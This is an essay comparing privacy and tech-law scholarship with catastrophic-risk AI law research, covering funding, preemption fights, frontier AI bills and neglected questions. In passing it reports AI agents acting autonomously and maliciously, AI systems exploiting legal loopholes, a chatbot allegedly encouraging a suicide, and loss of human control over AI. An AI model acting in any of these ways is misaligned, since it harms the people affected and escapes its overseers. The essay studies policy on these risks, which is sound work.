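In the papers and interviews that Angel studied, scholars' goals for the rules changed as the field turned from individual control toward outright duties for companies. In the 1990s, the goal they mostly described was a free and varied society in which people make up their own minds. Paul Schwartz warned in 1992 that people who don't know who will see their records tend to behave as the government would like. In 2000, Julie Cohen argued that democratic self-government depends on citizens who can choose independently.

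More recent scholars often describe a society that treats marginalized groups equally and holds companies to account. In interviews with Angel, Woodrow Hartzog hoped for privacy rules that spread power fairly among groups, and Ari Waldman wanted an economy that doesn't profit from extracting people's data. Anita Allen thought giving Americans real control over their privacy would mean changing the business models of most companies, including many outside the technology industry. Privacy scholars had already raised concerns about corporate power in the 1990s, but they had since become more confident that law could redistribute it.

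Someone with these hopes has good reason to study hiring software or data brokers, where there is a company to regulate and people who lose out. The link between these hopes and scholars' choice of topics is still an inference, because nobody has watched privacy scholars choose their topics as Bliss watched the Legal Priorities Project. Angel calls these visions only one of many possible reasons for the field's changing proposals. The study is a draft that largely leaves out government surveillance, and it attributes views to "a big portion" of scholars without counting them. None of the hopes it reports involves preventing human extinction, but people discussing privacy law have little reason to mention extinction even if they worry about it.

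The newer group also talks about equality. Some of the people Bliss interviewed had campaigned for social justice and saw their work as a continuation of that. One wanted to "treat everyone as equal, not just in space, but also in time." They regularly discussed how a catastrophe would hurt poor people most, and some reminded themselves that the $5,000 cost of an event could have saved a child's life. One gave money to fight global poverty because "my heart is there", but worked on the long-term future.

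Others gave less weight to what people want today. One participant thought it could be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of present humans, because they are bad at judging unlikely dangers and at caring about people in the distant future. Most still felt accountable to people alive today. The clearest difference in values is therefore how much future people count, especially people who may never exist.

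The two groups also feel differently about blame. Waldman sees the information industry's power as the problem that law has to solve. Bliss was surprised by how little hostility existential-risk advocates expressed toward outsiders, and one advocate contrasted the work with earlier protests that had "a clear enemy." This difference may help explain why mainstream scholars write more about corporate abuses and catastrophic-risk researchers write more about oversight and incentives, though nobody has tested the idea.

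Bliss is sympathetic to the project, and the article discloses that Bliss came to take part in its strategy discussions, thinks existential risk matters, and invited participants to comment on a draft. It also considers a less flattering explanation. The group was disproportionately white, male and from elite universities, which might have made its members less sensitive to present suffering. But the faculties of elite American law schools have a similar history, so this doesn't easily account for a difference between the two groups.

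A legal fellowship in Nairobi gives a little evidence that people's priorities depend partly on who they spend time with. Some of its roughly 60 law students at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" beside poverty, hunger and corruption. After eleven weeks they rated people in the far future as the cause most deserving of concern, according to the Legal Priorities Project member who led the program and surveyed them. They had just spent those weeks with an advocate of the idea, and there was no control group. Privacy scholars who bring their drafts to the same workshop each year presumably influence one another's priorities too.

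### How likely is a catastrophe?

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) introduced newcomers to the subject's main topics: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and the effects on taxes and jobs. He discussed extinction in a short section near the end, "On the AI Apocalypse", although he acknowledged that the danger, if real, would seem to dwarf the others.

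Calo considered three ways AI could threaten humanity. First, an AI might deliberately turn on people, an idea that had almost no support in computer science research at the time. Second, it might destroy the world by accident while pursuing some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. Calo doubted that a machine could be both primitive enough to pursue such a goal and clever enough to outwit everyone. Third, people might use AI to attack society, perhaps by compromising nuclear security or destabilizing markets. Calo found this more worrying but saw few ways it could lead to extinction.

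The objection to the paperclip story is the weakest part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the example famous, argued that a system's ability to reach goals is separate from how sensible those goals are, so a machine could be brilliant at planning and still have a ridiculous aim.

Calo granted in the primer that even a remote chance of extinction might deserve some attention, but he called opportunity cost the strongest argument against giving it too much. He argued that work on a "quixotic existential threat" takes time from problems that AI already causes. Solon Barocas, whose work on hiring software helped define the established field, supplied the warning that the result could be an "AI Policy Winter." Calo was aware of the other side. He thanked Helen Toner, who later wrote for LawAI's readers, and cited a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an effective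 altruist organization.

How much the forecast matters depends on whose lives count. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over a century. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, has suggested that the total from all causes is probably below 1%, according to Bliss. Suppose for simplicity that such a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and that a program of legal research could cut its probability by one part in a thousand. Effective altruists estimate that good health charities can save a life for $2,000 to $5,000. At the higher price, the research would have to cost less than the amount in the last column to do better:

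| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Deaths the research prevents | Cost of saving as many lives through health charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 800,000 | $4 billion |
| 1% | 80 million | 80,000 | $400 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 800 | $4 million |

In the last row, the research is not worth more than $4 million, and LawAI alone spent more than that in 2025. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born could reach the opposite conclusion from the same row, because there might be vastly more of them. Someone who doubts that law could reduce the risk at all would reject the research even in the first row, so two scholars could agree on the odds and still choose different work.

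Bliss cites the Legal Priorities Project's survey of law professors, who generally believed that legal action today could affect existential risk and the long-term future. But believing this takes much less commitment than building a career on it.

Forecasts have changed since 2017, when Calo's primer drew on a mainstream view that machines able to form an intent to harm were hundreds of years away. That part of the primer has aged badly, since Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes recent examples of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. But the article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. The subject has also reached ordinary politics. By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was inviting other senators to a briefing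 on AI's dangers, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

In a later opinion piece for the magazine *Undark*, Calo still called annihilation a speculative risk and said that prioritizing it would distract from protecting vulnerable people. He also questioned the motives behind talk of extinction, which he suspected raises the status of the people closest to AI and points toward rules they would find easy to follow. That is a fair reason to look closely at what companies propose, but not every law aimed at catastrophe suits them. OpenAI, for example, opposed California's SB 1047.

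The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a milder position, accepting that extreme risks are possible but putting more urgent harms first, especially while researchers have limited resources. LawAI, by contrast, argues for radical efforts to keep society's options open. It openly makes a forecast a premise of its argument, calling the case overwhelmingly strong for anyone who believes that transformative AI is possible.

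If privacy scholars avoided frontier models mainly because they thought catastrophe was unlikely, more of them should have started studying those models as the warnings became mainstream. Their 2026 conference had more papers on AI than the year before, but no main paper on the oversight of advanced models. The change may just be slow, since papers take a long time to write. Forecasts are a well-supported explanation for the newer group's choice of questions, but without a survey of how likely privacy scholars think catastrophe is, forecasts are only a plausible guess about the older group's choice.

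### Money and careers

Grants to the Legal Priorities Project can't have caused its founders' original interest, because the Harvard effective altruists had the idea in 2018, before there was an organization to fund. The movement's career advice didn't encourage that interest either. According to Bliss, effective altruist law students used to be told to take well-paid jobs and "earn to give", meaning donate much of their income to effective charities. One participant remembered the attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless." A student who wanted the movement's approval could have won it more easily by joining a corporate law firm.

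However, the dates don't settle whether the money followed the researchers' interest or encouraged it. Open Philanthropy had already made its large grant for AI work at UCLA's law school in 2017, so a well-informed student in 2018 could have guessed that donors would pay for more. The founders and many of the donors also belonged to the same movement, and when a funder and a researcher already agree, the record looks much the same in either case.

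Money explains much of the group's size. Students can develop an idea in their spare time, but LawAI's 28 staff need salaries, and some of the thousands who apply for its fellowships must be doing so partly because they hope for a job. It is harder to tell whether donors also influence which topics it studies. The Legal Priorities Project may have turned from future generations to American AI law because funding for the whole movement had fallen sharply, or because ChatGPT had just made AI a more promising subject under the group's own test.

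The same check gives a similar result for the established field. Calo, who co-directs a lab, disclosed that it received money from Microsoft and the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations. But the field's questions are older than most of this money. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a framework for judging biased computer systems, and the privacy articles in Angel's study go back to 1992, fourteen years before Google's gift to Stanford's internet law center.

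The primer would have disappointed Microsoft if the company had hoped for gentle treatment. Calo argued for binding policy over ethical codes, and warned that the few companies dominating AI would prefer codes because they could ignore them without penalty. Waldman and Allen want changes that would cost technology companies much more. Corporate money could still have had subtler effects, such as helping some research centers grow or discouraging researchers from proposing certain projects. One disclosure and a few known gifts are too little evidence to tell whether it did.

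University careers probably influence the choice of questions more than sponsors do. Law schools need people to teach subjects such as torts and constitutional law, and a professor with ten years of work on Section 230 gives up a lot by starting over. Calo told Hendrix that technology now affects nearly every area of law, so scholars of law and technology need something to distinguish them from their colleagues. He thinks a common method can do it, which gives those scholars a reason to prefer questions that the method handles well. Tenure weakens these pressures because it lets professors write about almost anything, as Sunstein did.

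Some scholars' choices are hard to explain by conviction alone. Chinmayi Sharma's values and forecasts probably didn't change in the few months between the 2025 privacy conference and the article that LawAI listed, but she had a different audience and different co-authors.

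## Do the two agendas compete, or are they merging?

Critics of catastrophic-risk research often argue that it takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, made this case in a 2023 *Scientific American* article that dismissed "end-of-humanity hype". Ryan Calo and Kate Crawford had argued something similar in *Nature* in 2016, so the idea was familiar to technology lawyers long before ChatGPT.

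Others complain that talk of present harms pushes catastrophe off the agenda. The philosopher Huw Price made this complaint in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, the need to act on AI's present harms is not a reason to stop discussing catastrophe.

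Both complaints assume that something is scarce, whether public concern, researchers, money or legislators' time. The critics' claim also depends on several causal steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), question whether talk of extinction leads to more investment in AI, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They accept that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

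### Do stories about extinction make people care less about bias?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results.

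Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. In the first study, people who read these headlines also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those immediate harms.

In one contrary result from the second study, the same headlines lowered people's ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third study found no such drop.

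The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But people can rate every danger highly, whereas a committee has to divide limited time between topics such as biological weapons and hiring software. Five headlines are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

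### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied researchers instead of the public. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics among 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. By keyword, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics, and 609 about both.

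Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. If two groups of similar size mixed freely, the figure would be about 50%.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the separation. More than half of the 4,564 authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, but the calculation seems to have no category for them. Safety authors had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors. These percentages are consistent with the overall figure only if every author counted is assigned to a single field. For example, 130 collaborations within safety, 100 within ethics and 47 between them would give almost exactly the published results. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left out the authors who used keywords from both fields or assigned each of them to one.

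Roytburg and Miller also found that the co-authorship network depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the safety and ethics fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this dependence has little to do with the divide. The better evidence of separation is that a chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance.

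Neither study sampled legal scholars. Co-authorship would also be a weaker measure in law, where many professors write alone. Even complete separation wouldn't show that the fields compete, since two groups can ignore each other without taking anything from each other.

### Scholars who cross over

Within law, the evidence is mostly about individuals. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, went to both sides' meetings in 2025. At the privacy conference in May, he presented a study, written with Chen Sun and Rishab Nithyanand, of whether companies know what they do with people's data. Privacy enforcement assumes that they do, but this is often false, according to the conference's summary. In August, he attended the workshop on law-following AI in Cambridge. He told LawAI that it was "the summer's professional highlight" and had produced ideas for papers.

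The two subjects are related because California's SB 53 also relies on companies to describe their own conduct. If companies misunderstand their own data practices, there is reason to doubt their safety reports too.

Matthew Tokson and Chinmayi Sharma, who co-wrote the 2024 list of open questions, came to catastrophic risk from cyberlaw. Justin Curl, who also writes for both audiences, has tried to fit the two agendas into one framework. His slides, *AI Policy and the Legal System*, list six kinds of harm, including biased automated decisions, surveillance, and cyber or physical attacks. He then follows the supply chain from chip makers to ordinary users and asks where the law should intervene. Compute regulation falls near the start of the chain, where he warns that rules are blunter. Lawyers from either side could use the framework, although extinction isn't one of the six harms.

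Most of this movement seems to be from mainstream scholarship toward catastrophic-risk research. None of the more than 200 people on PLSC's 2025 participant list gives LawAI as an affiliation, but LawAI's events attract professors from ordinary law schools, such as Michael Goodyear of New York Law School. The newer group also recruits directly at law schools. Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025) announces a lunch talk on "AI safety law" by Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib, with time for questions about careers.

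### Law reviews and a symposium that lacked funding

General law reviews have begun to accept the newer group's work. The *Fordham Law Review* published "Law-Following AI" in 2025. The *Wisconsin Law Review* accepted "Unbundling AI Openness", by Sharma, Parth Nobel and Alan Rozenshtein, for 2026. The *Virginia Law Review* accepted "AI Rights for Human Safety", by Salib and Simon Goldstein, and the *Notre Dame Law Review* accepted "Governing AI Agents", by Noam Kolt, who applies agency law to AI.

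Since students choose the articles, these acceptances mostly show that editors are interested. Familiar subjects such as property and agency may have helped.

Around the end of 2023, Arbel, Salib and Kevin Frazier had tried to speed this up. They planned to persuade a top law review to hold a symposium on AI safety, with a call for papers and a meeting of the chosen authors. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, recommended a grant for flights and hotels on Manifund, a platform where advisers distribute donors' money. He expected a symposium to greatly raise the subject's prestige among law professors. Manifund replied that it had already used up the money on other grants. Law reviews accepted the articles above anyway, so the missing grant may not have mattered much.

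### One clause against both sides' laws

Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is a better test of whether the agendas conflict, because a single clause can remove laws that both sides want. In May 2025, a House committee approved a budget provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to Lawfare, it covered any law regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." It had an exception for general laws that treat AI like other technology, but that would not have saved laws like these:

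| State law | Main concern | What states could not have enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Civil rights | Duties to prevent discrimination in hiring, lending and similar decisions |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Privacy | Notice and other rights when software makes important decisions |
| California's AB 2013 | Transparency | Public summaries of training data |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |

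SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills at the time, and California's rules on automated decisions were drafts, but the ban would have covered all three as soon as they took effect.

Legal scholars from the two sides do not seem to have issued a joint statement. The closest is the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to House leaders from a broad group of organizations, more than 140 according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The signers included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for safety rules on frontier models, also signed, as did the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna was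 director of research. The signers warned of harms ranging from unfair rents to biological weapons, and admitted that they would disagree about other parts of the bill.

The letter had links to legal scholarship. Three EPIC staff members attended the privacy conference ten days later, and the Georgetown center is part of a law school. LawAI didn't sign, but its lawyers briefed congressional staff on the clause's legal problems. They did not reject preemption altogether. Charlie Bullock of LawAI has argued that Congress should preempt state law gradually, in narrow categories, in exchange for meaningful federal rules.

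The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) recalled that vote in a November letter opposing two new attempts at preemption. Supporters wanted to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill, and the White House was preparing an executive order. State attorneys general objected to the defense bill plan and pointed to the data privacy laws of twenty states, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), which describes California's frontier law as a further step. President Trump signed the executive order in December. It could not repeal state laws, but it created a task force to challenge them in court. LawAI had doubted the legal grounds for such challenges.

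Preemption also has serious defenders. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), several organizations supported a temporary ban on certain state laws so that companies would have one predictable standard while Congress wrote a national one. Their concern about differing state laws is reasonable, and Matthew Gaske's "Smoothing the AI Patchwork", a short paper at the 2026 privacy conference, addressed the same problem. The problem seems less urgent for frontier models, since New York has already amended its law to resemble California's, than for automated decisions, where state rules differ more.

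### Would either side trade away the other's laws?

Both sides oppose a ban on all state AI laws, but a narrower ban could divide them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states from having laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

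That wording would probably have displaced much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers, but left most of Colorado's act in place, because that act regulates how companies use software. A civil rights group could have accepted the draft without giving up much, unless it wanted states to require bias tests during development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI".

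A Senate draft in September offered safety advocates more. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on the final wording, catastrophic-risk researchers could have gained a federal power many of them want, while people rejected by hiring software could have lost their state protections.

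Many safety groups refused that kind of bargain. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations asked the Senate for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed, as did Public Citizen and Consumer Reports. Seven of the 20 had also opposed the 2025 clause, counting Demand Progress and its lobbying affiliate as one.

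EPIC and the Leadership Conference did not sign this time, and the letter doesn't mention discrimination or privacy. The two sides apparently find it easier to agree on protecting state laws than on what a federal law should contain.

In a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower advocates supported federal protection for AI whistleblowers but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption of state laws. The coalition argued that the protection would be worth less without those laws, because employees would have fewer violations to report and nobody would act on their reports.

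### The bills of late 2026

By December 2026, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift. Even the FRONTIER Act has changed. In July, its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

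The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.

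If one of these bills passed in its current form, the established field would lose no state law on discrimination or privacy. It might even gain from the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Both agendas also benefit from well-staffed state attorneys general, who enforce both kinds of law, although cases about biased hiring programs and false safety reports compete for the same lawyers' time.

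The two agendas are most likely to compete for legislative time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That shows a shortage of time, but because all eleven were waiting, it doesn't show that bills about catastrophe delayed bills about bias.

The three frontier proposals would do little about ordinary hiring or credit software, which uses far too little compute to count as frontier AI. If Congress passes only one major AI law in the next session, it will probably be about dangerous models. Workers and borrowers would still depend mainly on older civil rights statutes and state law, so how far the final bill preempts state law may matter more to them than anything else in it.

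## Which questions has each side left largely unstudied?

Under the Fourth Amendment, the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators might need something like a warrant to work inside AI companies. Many privacy scholars are experts on that amendment, but no summary in the programs of their last two annual conferences mentions the issue. They may have overlooked it or reasonably left it to others.

A subject counts as largely unstudied by one side if at most two of that side's titles are mainly about it, out of the 154 conference papers and 75 LawAI publications already counted, and if either a targeted search finds little more or scholars on that side have described the gap themselves. A search can cover the conference summaries, LawAI's older publication lists, and the best-known books and articles, but not every law review, so each entry also needs to include the best counterexample.

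Counting papers alone would produce mistakes, such as treating welfare as a gap in the established field. Citron's work on due process began with benefits systems, but only one of the 154 conference papers is mainly about welfare benefits. In that paper, according to PLSC's summary, Michele Gilman argues that fraud-detection software accuses needy claimants while criminal syndicates steal billions.

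### Chips, stolen models and AI kept in-house

Neither conference program has a paper on compute, chip exports, the theft of model weights or the loss of human control over AI. The word "control" appears several times in PLSC's 2026 summaries, in reference to things like parents' control of phones and software's control of workers. In 2025, Ronald Coleman warned of a potentially "existential threat" to a criminal defendant's right to confront witnesses.

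Outside the conference, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman studied chips and cloud computing in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked whether a few suppliers have too much market power and considered remedies that American law has long applied to railroads and utilities, such as a duty to treat customers equally. They did not examine how a government could use chips to find a dangerous training run. Specialists in trade and national security law already write about chip exports, so privacy scholars lose little by leaving that subject to them.

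The neglect of model-weight theft is harder to excuse. Every US state requires companies to notify people when hackers steal certain personal information, and the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over poor data security since the early 2000s. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog drew on that record in *Breached!* (2022) to argue that the law concentrates too much on the company that suffered the breach and too little on everyone else who made it possible. Much of this experience could apply to AI models, although the notification laws don't cover weights because they aren't personal information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights but sets no minimum standard. A scholar of data breaches would know which security standards courts have been able to enforce, and whether those standards made companies more careful.

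Established scholars could also help answer questions about inspecting AI companies. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because a hotel had no chance to object before a neutral decision maker. Owners of "closely regulated" businesses have less protection, but the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. A law that put evaluators inside an AI laboratory would need either a procedure for objections or a good argument that AI should be the fifth. *Future frontiers for research in law and AI* (O'Keefe, Maas and Tay, 2025) lists the Fourth Amendment's limits on regulating internal use as a question for future research.

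Mainstream scholars know how to study what happens inside companies. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Ari Waldman interviewed and observed people at technology companies to find out how the companies weaken privacy rules they say they follow. Nobody seems to have done similar work on AI models that developers don't release.

Emergency powers are also largely unstudied. Daniel Slate's 2026 conference paper comes closest to addressing them. Slate points out that governments get more freedom to collect data in an emergency and that the data remains after the emergency ends, so he wants rules on later uses such as training AI. But in his summary he doesn't discuss who could order a company to switch off a dangerous model.

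The established field has dealt with shutdowns of phone service. In 2011, San Francisco's regional rail system cut phone service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued to obtain the federal government's protocol for shutting down mobile networks, and an appeals court mostly sided with the government in 2015. People who use an AI model for their work would have the same questions about an order to shut it down: who can give the order, how long it can last and how they can challenge it. LawAI has studied related powers in a commentary on what the Defense Production Act allows the government to do to Anthropic and in an article called "AI Nationalization".

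### Posner, Scherer and Tutt

The established field has older and better counterexamples on the loss of human control. Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) includes superintelligent robots in a list of dangers that runs from asteroids to bioterrorism. The robots get little space, and the book is more useful for its method, which is to put a price on extinction. One of its cases is a particle accelerator that critics feared might create a form of matter able to destroy the Earth. Posner priced human extinction at $600 trillion and supposed that the chance was one in 10 million a year:

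$600 trillion / 10 million = $60 million a year

The accelerator's scientific benefits would have to exceed its running costs by at least that much. Posner wanted a federal board to review such projects before they went ahead. Weil's billion-dollar damages award depends on the same kind of multiplication, with equally uncertain probabilities.

Matthew Scherer wrote more directly about AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when no human can. He proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary, but the maker of an uncertified system would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, while the maker of a certified one would be liable only for negligence.

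Scherer also worried that people could develop AI discreetly, with little visible equipment. Advocates of compute thresholds assume that development requires equipment that is hard to hide. Scherer's worry will matter again if developers learn to train frontier models across many small sites.

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt suggested that a regulator could grade algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain. The grades would range from programs that always behave the same way to algorithms that can repeatedly improve themselves. Only the most dangerous algorithms would need the regulator's approval before release, which is close to the MONITOR Act's approach.

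Loss of control remains largely unstudied, with only one book and two articles in thirteen years. But those works show that an established scholar could publish on the subject before the Legal Priorities Project existed. Scherer later joined the Center for Democracy & Technology to work on workers' rights.

### What catastrophic-risk researchers leave to others

The gaps on the other side are easier to document. LawAI's sampled titles from 2025 and 2026 include almost nothing on discrimination, policing, welfare benefits, workers' data, children's safety or data protection. Thirty-six older titles, from 2021, 2022 and September 2023 to January 2025, add little. They include Cecil Abungu's article on discrimination, a post on privacy and liability, and two articles on AI judges. The articles on judges are the closest to the topic of sentencing, and LawAI lists Christoph Winter as the author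 of one and the first author of the other.

The 2024 list of open questions has nothing on sentencing, benefits or children either. Arbel and colleagues ask how to treat the data of "human subjects", but only when a government uses generative AI for offensive influence campaigns. The newer group has written about workers who blow the whistle at AI companies, but they are a tiny and mostly well-paid part of the workforce. By contrast, at least six papers at the last two privacy conferences were about children's data, parental controls or age checks.

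Some newer work does deal with harm to individual users. Lior (2026) considers a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, a commentary that LawAI republished from Lawfare. OpenAI had suspended the 18-year-old attacker's account in June 2025 over disturbing conversations, but decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026, she killed eight people and herself.

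Lior counts 29 states with a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*, which requires therapists to protect people their patients threaten. Another 17 let therapists disclose a threat, and four have no rule. Lior thinks courts could impose a narrow version of this duty on AI companies. If a company's software flagged a conversation as dangerous, the company might have to restrict the account or alert the authorities or an emergency contact. A court could then apply the ordinary negligence test of whether the company acted reasonably, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

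Lior would consider extending the duty to warn to cover users who may harm themselves. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father claims that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks and Google never restricted it. Lior suggests that whom a company should warn could depend partly on the user's age. Among LawAI's recent titles, this is about the closest to a discussion of children's safety.

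Privacy scholars would recognize several of the difficulties Lior raises. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and content reviewers have less training. A user who talks about violence often names no victim, so it is unclear whom to protect. A broad duty could also push companies to monitor every user or to stop monitoring altogether. But Lior also argues that a duty to disclose is easier to justify online because users have so little confidentiality there. Privacy scholars would probably answer that this lack of confidentiality is a reason to give users more of it.

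The commentary shows that the newer group can work on individual harms when a case requires it. But it is only one commentary, and the attack it discusses killed far fewer people than SB 53's threshold of 50 for a catastrophe.

### LawAI's list of future frontiers

LawAI has itself listed eight subjects where research is missing, which O'Keefe, Maas and Tay presented in July 2025 as ready for other scholars to take up. They include government-built models, internal use, legal loopholes, AI in law and government, technologies that defend against risks from AI, and approval rules for AI when its development is decentralized.

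Legal loopholes are a problem because AI systems may find harmful but lawful actions and take them before a legislature can respond. Lawmaking is slow by constitutional design, so O'Keefe and colleagues want faster procedures that stay within constitutional limits.

The item on approval rules is the most surprising, because it casts doubt on an approach that LawAI has done much to develop. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, several researchers proposed requiring government approval for any model trained with enough compute. O'Keefe and colleagues now have serious doubts about how long that would work, because developers are getting better at training models across scattered sites and newer models gain much of their ability by reasoning for longer. They suggest studying licenses for driving, hunting and practicing law, which people mostly respect even though the government can't watch everyone.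 The comparison is weaker for catastrophes, because driver licensing still works when some people ignore it, while a single unlicensed model might cause a disaster.

LawAI has begun work on parts of the list. Its late-2026 publications include an explanation of how companies should report internal use under SB 53 and an article on "comprehension audits" for automated AI research. It has also published on AI in the executive branch. None of the 2026 titles in the sample is clearly about decentralized approval or closing loopholes.

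### What privacy scholars say is missing

No scholar or conference in the established field seems to have published a comparable list. The closest substitute is what individual authors say in their conference summaries, and these complaints are fairly specific:

- Stav Zeitouni thinks privacy law lacks a theory of its own failure, so scholars would not know if they were already living in a world after privacy.
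- Megan Iorio and Tom McBrien say that nobody has systematically studied how the Ninth Circuit interprets Section 230.
- Erika Douglas says that regulators neglect company mergers, which transfer personal information in bulk.
- Paul Ohm and Susan Freiwald think scholars have paid too little attention to "superwarrants", the surveillance rules that demand more than the Fourth Amendment does.
- Susan Tanner used software to analyze the language of privacy law and found that it emphasizes collection and consent while playing down harms from inference and prediction.

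Most of these authors want the field to look more closely at law it already studies, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues try to forecast what technology will make necessary. Tanner's finding is the closest to that second approach, because it is about how AI changes the harm. Both kinds of statement should be discounted somewhat, because an author who submits a paper has a reason to call its subject neglected, and LawAI's list is partly an advertisement for what LawAI may do next.

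### Do AI laws change what companies do?

Scholars on both sides propose laws far more often than they study the effects of existing ones. Two papers at the 2025 and 2026 conferences come close to doing so. In one, Emma Lurie, Danaé Metaxa and Sorelle Friedler studied the rules that require federal agencies to disclose their use of AI, and found that disclosure often comes too late for people to contest a decision.

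The other paper is about Meta's delivery of housing advertisements. The Justice Department had accused Meta of showing them unequally to different groups, and in a 2022 settlement Meta agreed to change how it delivered them. It built a system to make the audience that sees an advertisement more like the audience the advertiser chose. Basileal Imana and three co-authors tested the system from outside Meta. According to PLSC's summary, the system raised advertisers' costs, limited how many people saw the advertisements, and could fail to improve access to them.

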